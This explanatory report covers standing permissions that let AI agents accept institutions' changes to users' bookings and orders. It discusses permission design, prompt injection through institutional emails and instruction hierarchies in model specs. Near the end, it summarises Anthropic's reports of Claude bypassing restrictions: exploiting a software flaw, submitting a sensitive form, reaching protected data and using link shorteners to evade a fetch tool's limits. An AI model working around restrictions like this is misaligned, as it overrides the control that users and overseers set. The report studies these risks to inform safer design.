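# Standing permissions for institutions to change a user's bookings, orders and agreements through an AI agent

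## Permissions for an institution to change what a user has arranged

A standing permission is consent that a person gives once to cover a class of later changes, within limits, until it expires or they withdraw it. People have long given companies such permissions, for example by letting a utility collect a bill that varies from month to month. AI agents, which act for a user through the user's own accounts, could extend the practice to bookings, orders, subscriptions and many other kinds of agreement. An airline, shop or landlord would propose a change to something the user has already arranged, and the user's agent would accept it without asking the user.

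Suppose a traveller is booked on a 09:10 flight on Friday, and on Tuesday the airline tells the traveller's agent that the flight will leave at 10:25. The agent can accept the new time, refuse it and ask for another flight or a refund, or put the question to the traveller (a referral). The traveller has told the agent in advance to accept any new time that is on the same day, from the same airport, at no extra cost and within 90 minutes of the original departure. The new departure is 75 minutes later, which is within these limits, so the agent accepts and tells the traveller afterwards. If the airline had chosen 11:30, the agent would have had to ask the traveller.

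### Three kinds of change

The traveller's booking can change in three ways that are easy to confuse. In a requested change, the traveller tells the agent to find a later flight, and the agent asks the airline for one. In a proposed change, the airline proposes the change, which takes effect only if the traveller or the agent agrees. In a change under the contract, the airline can move the flight without further agreement because the traveller accepted terms allowing this when booking.

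Standing permissions cover changes proposed by an institution, which carry a risk that changes requested by the user mostly lack. When a traveller asks for a later flight, the instruction comes from the person the agent serves, and the main danger is that the agent does the job badly. When the airline proposes a later flight, the airline, which has its own interests, chooses the new time and the timing and wording of the message.

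OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives one example of a change the user requests and one of a change a company has already made. In the first, a personal agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. This counts as a requested change even though the agent suggested it. In the second, the user's internet bill has already gone up unexpectedly when the agent notices the increase and looks for a better deal. The moved flight lies between the two because the airline has made an offer and is waiting for a reply.

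One message often involves both a proposed change and existing contractual rights. For example, an airline may be entitled to move a flight, while the traveller is entitled to a refund if the new time does not suit. Because the airline can impose the new time anyway, the only effect of accepting is to give up the refund. An agent that treats the message as a harmless notice could accept without realising this. In other cases, an institution is unsure whether its terms allow a change, and it benefits considerably from the user's express agreement because it no longer has to rely on those terms.

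### What each party wants

The traveller wants to be left alone about small changes, to hear about large ones, and to be able to undo a mistake. The airline wants a quick answer, few refunds and a record that the customer agreed. The company that provides the agent wants it to finish tasks with few interruptions, and does not want to be blamed when a task goes wrong. A provider that earned money from shops or airlines would also have some reason to make its agent easy for them to deal with. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said Meta's agent carries no advertising but the company is exploring commerce opportunities that could bring in revenue.

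*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) presents an economic model of a dispute between a user, an agent provider and a platform where the user holds an account. Before the three bargain over the gains, the user invests in setting up and monitoring tasks, the provider in reliability and authorisation controls, and the platform in authentication and fraud prevention. If the platform can shut agents out at will, users and providers invest too little, because the platform could demand a larger share after they have invested. If users have an unconditional right to send an agent, the provider invests too little in safety, because some of the harm falls on other people. A third regime protects an agent's access only when the agent meets verifiable requirements, including explicit authorisation, revocability and auditability. This regime lost less value than the other two in the paper's simulations,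 which use illustrative numbers and do not estimate any real dispute.

Some institutions don't allow an agent to operate a user's account at all. The restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, Axios reported. Zhang and Xu note that agents add load to a platform's systems and weaken the signals it uses to detect fraud, but that a ban can also protect a business that depends on customers seeing its advertising and rankings. An institution that dislikes agents in general might still like a standing permission, because it offers fast agreement to the institution's own proposals, and that is a reason for users to look closely at what they are permitting.

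### Asking every time, or leaving it to the agent

Without a standing permission, the agent could ask about every proposed change. This protects travellers only if they read the question, and Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action can start to approve by reflex. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, expect the same because cookie banners taught people to respond out of habit and left them no better informed. Asking also takes time, and a traveller who is asleep or in the air cannot answer. Someone else may take the seat on a better flight in the meantime.

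The traveller could also leave everything to the agent's judgment, which takes no attention until something goes wrong. Jenkins and colleagues, reporting the conclusions of a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026, describe agents as poor at recognising the limits of their own competence and at noticing when the stakes call for a person. They also say that without explicit boundaries, nobody can measure whether an agent has kept to them. A traveller who never set a limit on delays has little basis for objecting when the agent accepts one of five hours.

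With a standing permission, the user answers the question once, in general terms, and the agent asks only about changes the permission doesn't cover. The workshop report mentions a similar approach as a practical direction, in which assistants learn what the user wants and ask only when they depart from the expected path. Those assistants infer the boundary, whereas a user who grants a standing permission states it. According to the report, where to set the threshold for asking "remains an open question". All of this is expert opinion rather than measurement, though the comparison with cookie banners is based on years of experience.

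### Consent, authority and access

Consent is agreement to something that another party will do. It usually ends once the act is done, so a patient who agrees to one injection must agree again before the next. Jenkins and colleagues observe that most online consent mechanisms also treat consent as a single event for a specified purpose. A standing permission stays in force after the first change, and the user gives it without knowing which changes the institution will make.

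Delegated authority is the power to act in another person's name. The agent's only power over the booking is what the traveller has and passes on. Zhang and Xu likewise define a delegation right as an account holder's revocable and limited authority to have an automated proxy use privileges the holder already has. The moved flight involves both consent and delegated authority, since the traveller consents to a class of changes by the airline and authorises the agent to respond to those changes on the traveller's behalf. A traveller could also consent without delegating, by telling the airline directly that any shift of under 90 minutes is fine.

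A mandate is a recorded authorisation. In banking, it is the form, on paper or online, that an account holder uses to let a company collect money. In the newer protocols for purchases by AI agents, it is a digitally signed record that other parties to the transaction can check.

Scope and token are terms from OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give one piece of software access to their account with another. A scope is a named category of access, such as reading a calendar or sending email. A token is the credential the software presents to show that the person granted the access. (Payment companies also use "token" to mean a stand-in for a card number.) Scopes limit what an agent can reach, but a standing permission also needs limits on what the agent may accept. An agent with full access to the traveller's airline account may be technically able to accept any new time, however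 bad, so the 90-minute limit has to come from something other than the scope.

Revocation is the user's withdrawal of a permission before it expires, and it can cover less than the user expects. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, changing an app's permission setting does not revoke the access already granted to the account behind it, and the user must disconnect the account to do that. Jenkins and colleagues describe a harder case, in which one agent has handed part of a task to another and the second agent continues as if the consent were still in force.

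### Consumer agents in late 2026

Two products from the autumn of 2026 show how much an ordinary user can already do with such permissions. Meta announced Muse on 8 September and released it first in the United States. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it books travel, fills out forms, negotiates for the user and keeps working after the user closes the app. It checks with the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email or making a purchase, and it keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do. A separate system called Sentinel stands between Muse and the internet, and it allows each action Muse suggests, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time, Axios reported, and lower-risk actions that the user has already authorised go ahead without further approval.

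OpenAI launched its own personal agents, called dots, on 29 September for subscribers to its more expensive plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as always-on agents with their own cloud computer. The user sets a goal, connects the apps the dot needs and defines what it may do without asking. The advertised tasks include travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. On 2 December OpenAI opened dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that dots can now also sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords. This should let them reach institutions that offer no connection of their own.

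A message from an institution can prompt an AI agent to act. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a task can start in response to activity in a connected app, such as an incoming message. An airline's email could in principle trigger a reply without anyone watching.

OpenAI controls payment more tightly. Its ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details but requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of this over time. However, the check applies to purchases, and many proposed changes involve no purchase. A traveller pays nothing when accepting a later departure,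 nor does a customer when accepting a longer minimum term on a phone contract.

For everything else the user relies on general settings. ChatGPT offers up to four for a connected app: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions. The last is available only for some apps and accounts. OpenAI warns that an action may need extra review if it can affect another service or is difficult to undo. Accepting a new flight time plausibly does both, so under the low-risk setting the agent might well ask the traveller about the 75-minute change. With all actions allowed, it could accept a flight on the following day. The traveller wanted to approve changes of a certain size from this airline, and neither setting allows that. Muse's narrower permissions come closer because a user can limit them to one service and one period, but they too define what the agent may do, not how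 much the airline may change.

### How far older systems are a guide

There is little direct evidence on permissions that institutions hold and use through AI agents. The products are a few months old, and their controls do not yet include a way to permit or forbid an institution's proposals. Much of what can be said about such permissions comes from older systems in which one party holds lasting consent from another: direct debits, changes to contract terms and terms of service, and OAuth access. These systems have run long enough to show what companies do with a permission once they have it, and how often people check on it afterwards.

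The comparison is weakest when it comes to applying limits. A bank's payment system applies fixed rules to a few fields, such as who is collecting the money and from which account. It treats identical requests the same way every time, and a company cannot obtain a larger payment by changing how it describes it. An agent has to interpret ordinary language. An airline may call a new flight a minor schedule adjustment and mention further down that the traveller will now change planes in Frankfurt. Jenkins and colleagues stress that agents do not behave identically from one run to the next, and that outsiders can manipulate them by planting text in a message that the agent then follows as an instruction (prompt injection). They also point out that advertisers, platform operators and others put pressure on agents without hostile intent, through contractual terms, default settings or commercial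 incentives.

Developers can close part of this gap. One design in the workshop report puts hard-coded gates around certain actions and leaves the rest of the agent's reasoning flexible. Such a gate suits the 90-minute limit, which a simple program can check by subtracting one departure time from another, but not a limit such as "no less convenient than before".

In one respect, experience with direct debits and contract terms may make the prospects for agents look worse than they are. Much of the trouble with lasting permissions starts when people don't read notices, and an agent can read every notice in full on the day it arrives. That experience is therefore a better guide to how institutions behave and how inattentive users are than to whether an agent will recognise a change that goes too far.

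## Writing the limits of a permission

A program can check the traveller's 90-minute limit, but that limit doesn't specify whether the airline may use the permission twice, whether the travel agency that sold the ticket may use it, or when it ends. A well-formed permission specifies these in separate fields, shown here with example entries for a flight.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Who may use the permission | The airline operating the flight, and no reseller |
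| Which arrangement | One booking, identified by its reference |
| Which attributes may change | Departure and arrival times only |
| Largest single change | 60 minutes |
| Largest total change from the original | 90 minutes |
| Number of changes | Two |
| Required notice | 24 hours before departure |
| Time allowed for undoing | 12 hours after the agent reports the change |
| Expiry | The end of the day before departure |
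| When a change falls outside the limits | Ask the traveller, and keep the current booking meanwhile |

The last field sets how the agent handles changes the user did not foresee. If the agent must refer them to the user, a gap in the permission means the user has to answer one extra question. If the agent may use its own judgment, it can allow any unforeseen change it finds reasonable.

The undo period has no effect unless the airline agrees to let customers switch back. An agent can turn down a change that arrives too late, but it can't hold the old seat for 12 hours after accepting a new one. Some of the other fields have machine-readable counterparts in the constraint types of AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents.

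### The test for one change

Let x(0) be the arrangement as it stood when the user gave the permission, and x(k) the arrangement as it would stand after the k-th change. The agent accepts change k only if all of these conditions hold:

- d(x(k−1), x(k)) ≤ s
- d(x(0), x(k)) ≤ c
- k ≤ n
- t < T
- the user has not revoked the permission
- no protected attribute has changed

Here d measures the difference between two states of the arrangement, such as the number of minutes between two flight arrival times. The permission allows a single change of at most s, a total change from the original of at most c, and at most n changes. The count k includes the proposed change and those the agent has already accepted under the permission, but not proposals the user turned down. The decision is made on date t, and the permission expires on date T. A protected attribute, such as the number of stops, must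 stay as it was. Protection can also apply in only one direction, so that a fare may fall but not rise. If any condition fails, the agent refers the change to the user. A notice period adds another date comparison.

For example, a flight is due to arrive at 18:00, with s = 60 minutes, c = 90 minutes and n = 2. The traveller does not allow an added stop or a higher fare. The airline makes four proposals, all before the expiry date, and the traveller declines any that the agent refers to them.

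| Proposed arrival | Change from latest | Change from original | k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:50 | 50 minutes | 50 minutes | 1 | Accept |
| 19:40 | 50 minutes | 100 minutes | 2 | Refer: the total is above 90 |
| 19:20 | 30 minutes | 80 minutes | 2 | Accept |
| 19:25 | 5 minutes | 85 minutes | 3 | Refer: the agent has already accepted two changes |

The cap c matters because small changes can add up. With only s and n, the airline could move the arrival by as much as n × s, or 120 minutes. A cap has an effect only if the user sets it below n × s. The count n also limits changes that cancel out, which the cap does not. If an airline moves a flight 50 minutes later and then 50 minutes back, the distance from the original time is zero, but the traveller may have rearranged a taxi twice.

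Asking about a five-minute delay seems fussy, so a traveller might exempt changes of under ten minutes from the count, but not from the cap. The traveller should also decide whether approving a referred change resets the cap. If there is no reset and the traveller had agreed to 19:40, the booking would already be 100 minutes from the original time, and the agent would refer any further delay. The permission could instead treat that approval as fresh consent and measure from 19:40, which would allow up to 90 minutes more.

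A single limit d treats early and late changes alike. A flight that leaves 45 minutes early can do more harm than one that leaves 45 minutes late, so a carefully written permission sets a separate limit for each direction. Time and price also need separate limits. If the agent combined them into one score, a cheaper ticket could make up for a delay that the traveller would never have accepted.

### Limits without a number

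Phrases such as "an equivalent room" or "a similar product" give the agent no numbers to compare. Online supermarkets have long dealt with this problem, because goods can sell out between the order and the delivery. Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, lets customers name a specific replacement, ask for the "best match" or take a refund.

A named replacement works like a list with one entry. In the formula, d is zero for that item and infinite for everything else, so nobody has to interpret anything. With "best match", whoever picks the order decides what counts as similar, although on Instacart the customer then reviews the choice. On Staples' same-day delivery site, customers can narrow the best match with preferences such as similar price, same brand or gluten-free. Those instructions carry over to future orders until the customer changes them.

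According to Milkrun's *Substitutions*, if the substitute a customer named has also sold out, the grocery service's picker looks for the best match and gives a refund only if there is none. A Milkrun customer who names one brand of oat milk as a substitute has therefore permitted others. According to Shipt's *What are substitution preferences?*, when a customer has chosen a backup, the shopper contacts them only as needed.

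Defaults for missing items vary as much as fallbacks do. Shipt contacts the customer about every missing item unless they choose otherwise, while Sprouts' *Can I replace items after checkout?* lists best match as the default. Baymard, a usability research firm, observed a shopper who wanted no substitutions on Instacart's mobile site, where the default was best match. She found going through her order item by item so slow that she considered not ordering from the site.

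*The silliest supermarket substitutions revealed*, by Simmonds for the consumer group Which?, compares the rules of eight UK supermarkets. Five never charge more for a substitute than for the original item. Morrisons and Ocado charge the higher price, and Sainsbury's charges it but gives a voucher for the difference. All eight let customers hand back an unwanted substitute for a refund, but three don't let them opt out of substitutions beforehand. These rules set clear limits on price and a clear time for undoing a substitution, but the picker decides what counts as similar. Shoppers told Which? they had received lemon toilet cleaner instead of lemon juice, and pork steaks instead of vegan food.

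Shoppers accept most substitutes. Zeyveld (2024), in *Steering Consumers’ Learning*, analysed about 122,000 substitutions in collection orders at a US supermarket chain between February 2020 and March 2022. Customers accepted 88.0% of substitutes for flavoured milk, 90.6% for frozen french fries and 85.0% for granola bars. Acceptance does not show that the customer was happy, because the alternative was usually to go home without the item. *Navigating online order fulfillment failures* finds that substitutions recover lost sales but often lengthen the delay before a customer's next order.

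Zeyveld's figures also show that shoppers mind a change of vegetable or flavour more than a change of brand. When the substitute fries came from a different vegetable, such as sweet potatoes in place of potatoes, acceptance fell from 90.8% to 69.1%. When the substitute milk was a different flavour, it fell from 88.5% to 72.2%. A different brand changed acceptance by only two to four percentage points in each of the three categories.

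The attribute that matters most depends on the product. In *Sorry, the product you ordered is out of stock* (Hoang and Breugelmans, 2022), 3,405 UK shoppers placed simulated orders and then received a substitute with either the same brand or the same flavour. For crisps, they accepted 65% of same-flavour substitutes and 35% of same-brand ones, but for ketchup they accepted 55% of same-flavour substitutes and 71% of same-brand ones. These rates are lower than Zeyveld's, perhaps because the experiment chose substitutes at random within each type and shoppers would not go without food if they refused one.

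The closest evidence on pre-chosen substitutes comes from past purchases. In one round of Hoang and Breugelmans's experiment, shoppers accepted 73% of substitutes they had bought in the previous year and 40% of the others. In the other round, they accepted 84% and 56%. Buying a product is not the same as naming it as a backup, but both reflect the shopper's own choices. Even a crude price limit helps. RetailWire's *How Can Substitutions Be Improved In Online Grocery?* (2025) describes a study of a European grocery platform in which offering only substitutes within 50% of the original price improved success rates by more than 12 percentage points.

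A hotel guest could apply the same approach to "an equivalent room" by listing what must not change and setting numerical limits on what can. The guest might protect the number of beds, step-free access and free cancellation, allow the floor area to shrink by up to a tenth, and have the agent refer everything else to them. This works only if the guest knows which features matter. If the list omits the view, the agent can accept a room facing the car park. If the guest can see the hotel's other rooms in advance, naming two acceptable ones is safer.

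### Passing the permission on

An agent may hand part of its work to another agent, for example one that watches the traveller's inbox for messages from airlines. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, treat delegation as a contract whose terms a program checks each time an agent acts. They distinguish six types:

- Full delegation lets the agent act for the user without constraints.
- Scoped delegation covers only some of the user's actions or resources.
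- Conditional delegation holds only while a stated condition is true, such as the agent working inside a company's network.
- Temporal delegation depends on time, usually through an expiry date.
- Depth-bounded delegation sets a number K of times that authority may pass onward, so K = 0 forbids the agent to pass it on at all.
- Group delegation needs the approval of several people, which would suit a booking for two travellers.

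A permission can combine several of these limits. The flight permission covers only one booking and expires on a set date, and the traveller could add K = 0 to keep it with a single agent.

In Ibrahim and Li's worked example, a user named Bob has permission to view an engineering department folder and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent can open the folder only while the delegation is current and the agent has an active session tied to the department. When the hour is up or the session leaves the department, the agent loses access without Bob having to do anything.

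Ibrahim and Li also require authority to narrow as it passes along a delegation chain. To check this, a program needs a definition of "narrower", which Ibrahim and Li leave to each field of use. Numerical limits are easy to compare. A second agent's s, c and n must be no larger than the first agent's, its expiry no later, and its list of protected attributes no shorter. Cryptography can enforce part of this. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey systems that issue tokens whose permissions cannot expand when an agent delegates further.

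Limits on the number of changes are harder to pass on. Suppose the traveller's agent gives two helpers the flight permission, each with n = 2. The airline could then obtain four changes while each helper stayed within its limit. To prevent this, the helpers must share a count and update it before either accepts another change. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a history of actions and a budget, but its guarantee depends on admitting actions one at a time. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and named limits on accumulated actions as one of two main unsolved problems. The cap c largely avoids this difficulty for a single booking, because each helper can compare the proposed time with the same stored original time, without a running total.

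### Getting the limits from users

Few people will fill in ten fields for every booking, so researchers have looked for easier ways to get the same information. One is to let people set a rule for each broad kind of action. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another reviewed only the actions that a model had flagged. The third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

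The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided every action and 54% in the group helped by a model. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that decided every action remained statistically reliable. The rules themselves allowed few of the unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked. The rules reduced the number of questions from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time once setup was included.

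Yan concludes that people express a preference without committing to a rule that would settle later cases. This may be partly because the study offered only "allow", "ask" and "never". The agent tried to buy $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, and a participant who was happy with the insurance but not the pass could not set a $15 limit, so "ask" was a sensible answer.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents Conleash, a system that offers users narrower choices. It is designed for agents that connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Conleash describes each action by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does, such as reading or deleting. An earlier permission applies to a new action only if it covers all four of these. Otherwise Conleash asks the user and offers several versions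 of the permission, such as one for a single file, its folder or a wider set of folders. The version the user picks becomes a rule for later actions.

Users can also state prohibitions in plain language. A language model turns each one into candidate rules, and a separate call to the model writes test cases with expected answers. A conventional program runs the rules against these cases and sends the rules back for correction if any answer is wrong. After that, the program applies the rules without using the model to judge whether an action is acceptable. But the model still has to describe each new action, and a wrong description can lead to a wrong decision.

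Conleash made the right decision at 98.2% of steps in 984 test sequences. Li and colleagues generated these sequences with a language model and checked them by hand, so 50 real work sessions from six developers are a more demanding test. In those sessions, Conleash caught 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond what the developer had permitted. The usual "always allow" setting caught none, because it approves every later use of the same tool. Conleash was weaker at enforcing plain-language prohibitions, blocking only 73.9% of the test sequences that involved several services and broke such a prohibition.

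In a study of 16 people who already used AI agents, participants granted a reusable permission in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary settings, where a reusable permission covered the whole tool. This fits the idea that people commit more readily when they can set a narrow limit, though the study was small and its participants were more experienced than Yan's. Conleash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions participants wrote. The three failures came from vague wording such as "don't touch my photos".

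Conleash's rules cannot express a time limit such as "allow for today", and Li and colleagues say the rules also leave out conditions specific to one field. The flight permission needs both because it has an expiry date and a cap measured in minutes of delay. A developer would have to add both to the rule language before Conleash could apply the full test.

Translation errors remain a problem even when the user's rule is clear. Yan separately tested a language model that sorted tools into categories so that a program could apply the user's rules to them. With a "never" rule in place, the model's mistakes let through 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut this to 11%, but the model had been confident about most of its mistakes. An agent could catch some of these errors by showing the user a few test cases before the permission takes effect. For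 example, a traveller who had said "small delays are fine" would see that the agent would accept a move from 18:00 to 18:50 but ask about a move to 19:20. The traveller could then correct the limits before the airline proposed anything.

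## How an agent decides on a proposed change

The agent has to apply the traveller's limits to messages that the airline writes. For the flight due to arrive at 18:00, the traveller has allowed two changes of up to 60 minutes each and 90 minutes in total. The traveller has ruled out an added stop or a higher fare, and has protected a free checked bag and the right to a refund. The airline then sends an email headed "Your trip has been upgraded", which says that the flight will land at 18:40 and the traveller will move to a fare called Economy Select. A linked page shows that this fare includes neither the bag nor the refund.

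### From the message to the outcome

The agent first checks who sent the email. Anyone can put an airline's name in the sender line, so a careful agent treats the email only as a reason to check the traveller's airline account. It opens the account through an address it already has, not the link in the email, and looks for the same pending change. If the account shows no change, the agent leaves the booking alone and warns the traveller.

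A genuine sender may still lack permission. For example, the travel agency that sold a ticket can write from its real address even though the traveller gave permission only to the operating airline. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about requests from agents, arguing that authentication is necessary but does not settle what the sender may do. SAGA, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, therefore separates permission to contact an agent from authorisation of the requests that follow. Even when the sender has permission, the agent sometimes needs to check with the user. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's current rules for its models, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks the user first if the bank details have changed.

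The agent then converts the proposal into fields. If a model does this by summarising the email, the word "upgraded" can mislead it, and it might record a slightly later arrival and a better fare. It is safer to ignore the description and read the complete current and proposed bookings from the airline's own system. Software can then compare them field by field.

| Field | Current booking | Proposed booking | Limit | Result |
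|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 18:00 | 18:40 | 60 minutes per change, 90 in total | Pass |
| Stops | None | None | No increase | Pass |
| Price | €210 | €210 | No increase | Pass |
| Checked bag | Included | Not included | Protected | Fail |
| Refund | Allowed | Not allowed | Protected | Fail |

The agent refers the change because of the last two rows. If the airline's system did not show whether Economy Select included a bag, that cell would be blank, and the agent would have to treat the blank as a failure. Otherwise the airline could get a change through by leaving out the detail that would have stopped it.

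Comparing the fields takes only simple arithmetic, but the agent can start from the wrong numbers. It can miss an hour's delay if the two arrival times are in different time zones. If the software drops the date, an arrival at 00:20 the next day looks earlier than one at 18:00.

Refusing a change outside the limits could leave the traveller without a seat if the airline has already cancelled the old flight. Unless the traveller has asked for automatic refusals, the agent should refer the change to them and ask the airline to keep the current booking open. The referral should show what would change, which limit the change breaks and when the offer expires, so that the traveller can answer from a phone in a few seconds.

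Accepting a change has its own risks, because the facts can change after the agent checks them. Zhou and Zhang note that a withdrawn approval can invalidate an action already in the queue, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If the airline's website times out after the agent presses "accept", the agent should read the booking again before retrying. Just before accepting, it should also confirm that the page still offers the 18:40 arrival on the terms it checked. ZTAC, another system in the survey, does something similar for computer resources. It identifies the exact object before deciding, then verifies that the operation reaches that object.

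Finally, the agent records the decision and reports it to the traveller. A useful record contains the airline's message, the booking before and after, the version of the permission in force and the result of each test. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace an agent's action to a human, check that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. Few of the deployments they reviewed reliably achieve all three. Even when the record is correct, a model that writes the report from the airline's email may repeat the claim that the trip "has been upgraded". A program can avoid this by filling in a sentence template from the record: "Arrival moved from 18:00 to 18:40; one change left; you can undo this until 09:00."

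### Whose instructions count

A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so developers have to teach it whose instructions to follow. They call the parties it should follow its principals. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* names three for Claude: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. An airline that writes to a traveller's agent is not a principal. Under *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Claude should treat instructions in an email or a document as information. It can take into account that the airline wants a quick acceptance, but it should act on what its principals have asked for.

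OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, turns the same idea into a ranking. The October 2025 edition puts OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users' (OpenAI, 2025). Quoted text and tool output have no authority by default. The application labels each message with its source, and the model cannot change the label, so an email that the agent fetches from an inbox arrives as tool output. If the traveller pastes the same email into the chat without quotation marks, it arrives under the user's label, and the model has to work out which words are the traveller's.

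Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the newer edition, published on 29 October 2026, with its predecessor and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as a separate risk category and tells models not to bypass a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. It has also moved the rule on limiting side effects down to the user level, so users can explicitly override it.

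The ranking allows a standing permission because a principal can give authority to a source that otherwise has none. That authority can be narrow, as an example in the 2025 edition shows. A developer tells a shop's assistant to adapt its style to a customer's written preferences, but to ignore anything in them that affects substance. The preferences include ending each reply with a thank-you and granting any shipping discount the customer requests. The assistant should include the thank-you and refuse free shipping, and OpenAI counts a failure to do either as an error.

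Similarly, the traveller's permission lets the agent accept when the airline proposes an arrival at 18:50 and nothing else. Without the permission, the agent would have had to ask. If the airline's email also states that fare changes count as schedule changes, that statement has no effect, because the traveller gave the airline some say over arrival times but none over what the permission means. OpenAI likewise tells its models not to let lower-ranking text influence how they interpret higher-ranking instructions. Zhou and Zhang distinguish evidence from authority. For example, a trusted directory can supply a recipient's address, but it cannot authorize sending that recipient anything more.

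These rules deal mainly with instructions, and a misleading proposal may contain none. The "upgrade" email misdescribes a fare, so an agent can obey every rule about principals and still accept the change. The commentary *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* adds that a model should not trust information unless it trusts the source. That helps against strangers, but the airline is the natural source for facts about its own flights, and it also gains if the agent accepts. Surapani and colleagues describe the general problem that an outside service is both a place where an agent acts and a source of text that can steer the agent. The agent can reasonably rely on the airline's booking record while giving no weight to the airline's favorable descriptions of a change.

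### What the agent may do without asking

OpenAI's 2025 edition also requires the user and the model to share a clear "scope of autonomy". The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the model must stop for approval. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant replies with a list for the user to confirm before it books anything. The list includes a budget of $4,000, a hotel near Canary Wharf and a 24-hour deadline for finishing the reservations.

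The agent must keep to the agreed scope even when an action outside it seems to be in the user's interest. If the airline offers a free move to a flight that lands two hours earlier, and the permission doesn't cover that change, the agent has to ask the traveller. It has to ask even if the traveller is asleep and might lose the seat, because an agent that may exceed its limits whenever it sees a benefit gives the airline a reason to describe every change as beneficial.

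OpenAI recommends a partly structured record of the scope, so that the platform running the model can validate and enforce it. The suggested fields include the tools allowed, a latest time, a maximum cost and free-text details. Every scope must also set a time when the model stops acting until the user confirms a new one. A fare limit fits in the maximum cost field, and an expiry date fits in the latest time field. A 90-minute cap on delay has no matching field, so a developer would have to add one or leave the cap in the free text, where only a model can interpret it.

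Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models requires a model to fail a task that the rules block rather than work around them, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The 37-page draft is about keeping humans in control and is meant to guide models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal reports that Microsoft was not yet using it in training. A booking agent that followed this rule would leave a change unaccepted rather than look for a reading of the permission that allows it.

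All these documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec but acknowledges that the models in its products do not yet fully do so. In March 2026 it published tests to measure how closely models follow the spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

### Model judgment or fixed code

A developer can have the model read the permission, the booking and the airline's message, then decide whether the change fits. Alternatively, the model can only fill in the fields, while ordinary code applies the limits. The payment protocol AP2 uses code for verification.

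Model judgment handles unexpected situations better than rules do. A model might detect that a traveller arriving at 18:40 would miss the last ferry, even if the traveller never mentioned a ferry. Developers also increasingly want their models to use judgment. Anthropic asks Claude, in its constitution, to find the best action where rules fail to anticipate a situation, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

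But code gives the same result no matter how the airline words the email. A model that can make sensible exceptions can also make unjustified ones, especially when accepting the change would let it finish the task.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives evidence of this tendency. It covers four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data protected by a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-fetching tool. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The incidents show that a developer's written preference for stopping is not enough to make a model stop, but because they came from tests and internal work, they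 do not show how often a consumer's booking agent would break a limit.

Limits enforced in code can also leave gaps. In the link-shortening cases, Claude found a route that the fetch tool's fixed limits did not cover. A check on the "accept change" function does little if the agent can also reply "yes" by email or click a button in a browser. One remedy in Zhou and Zhang's survey is to keep the credentials away from the model. In SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of an operation, and a separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches. Another system, ceLLMate, intercepts the requests a browser sends, so it can catch actions that never pass through the agent's official tools.

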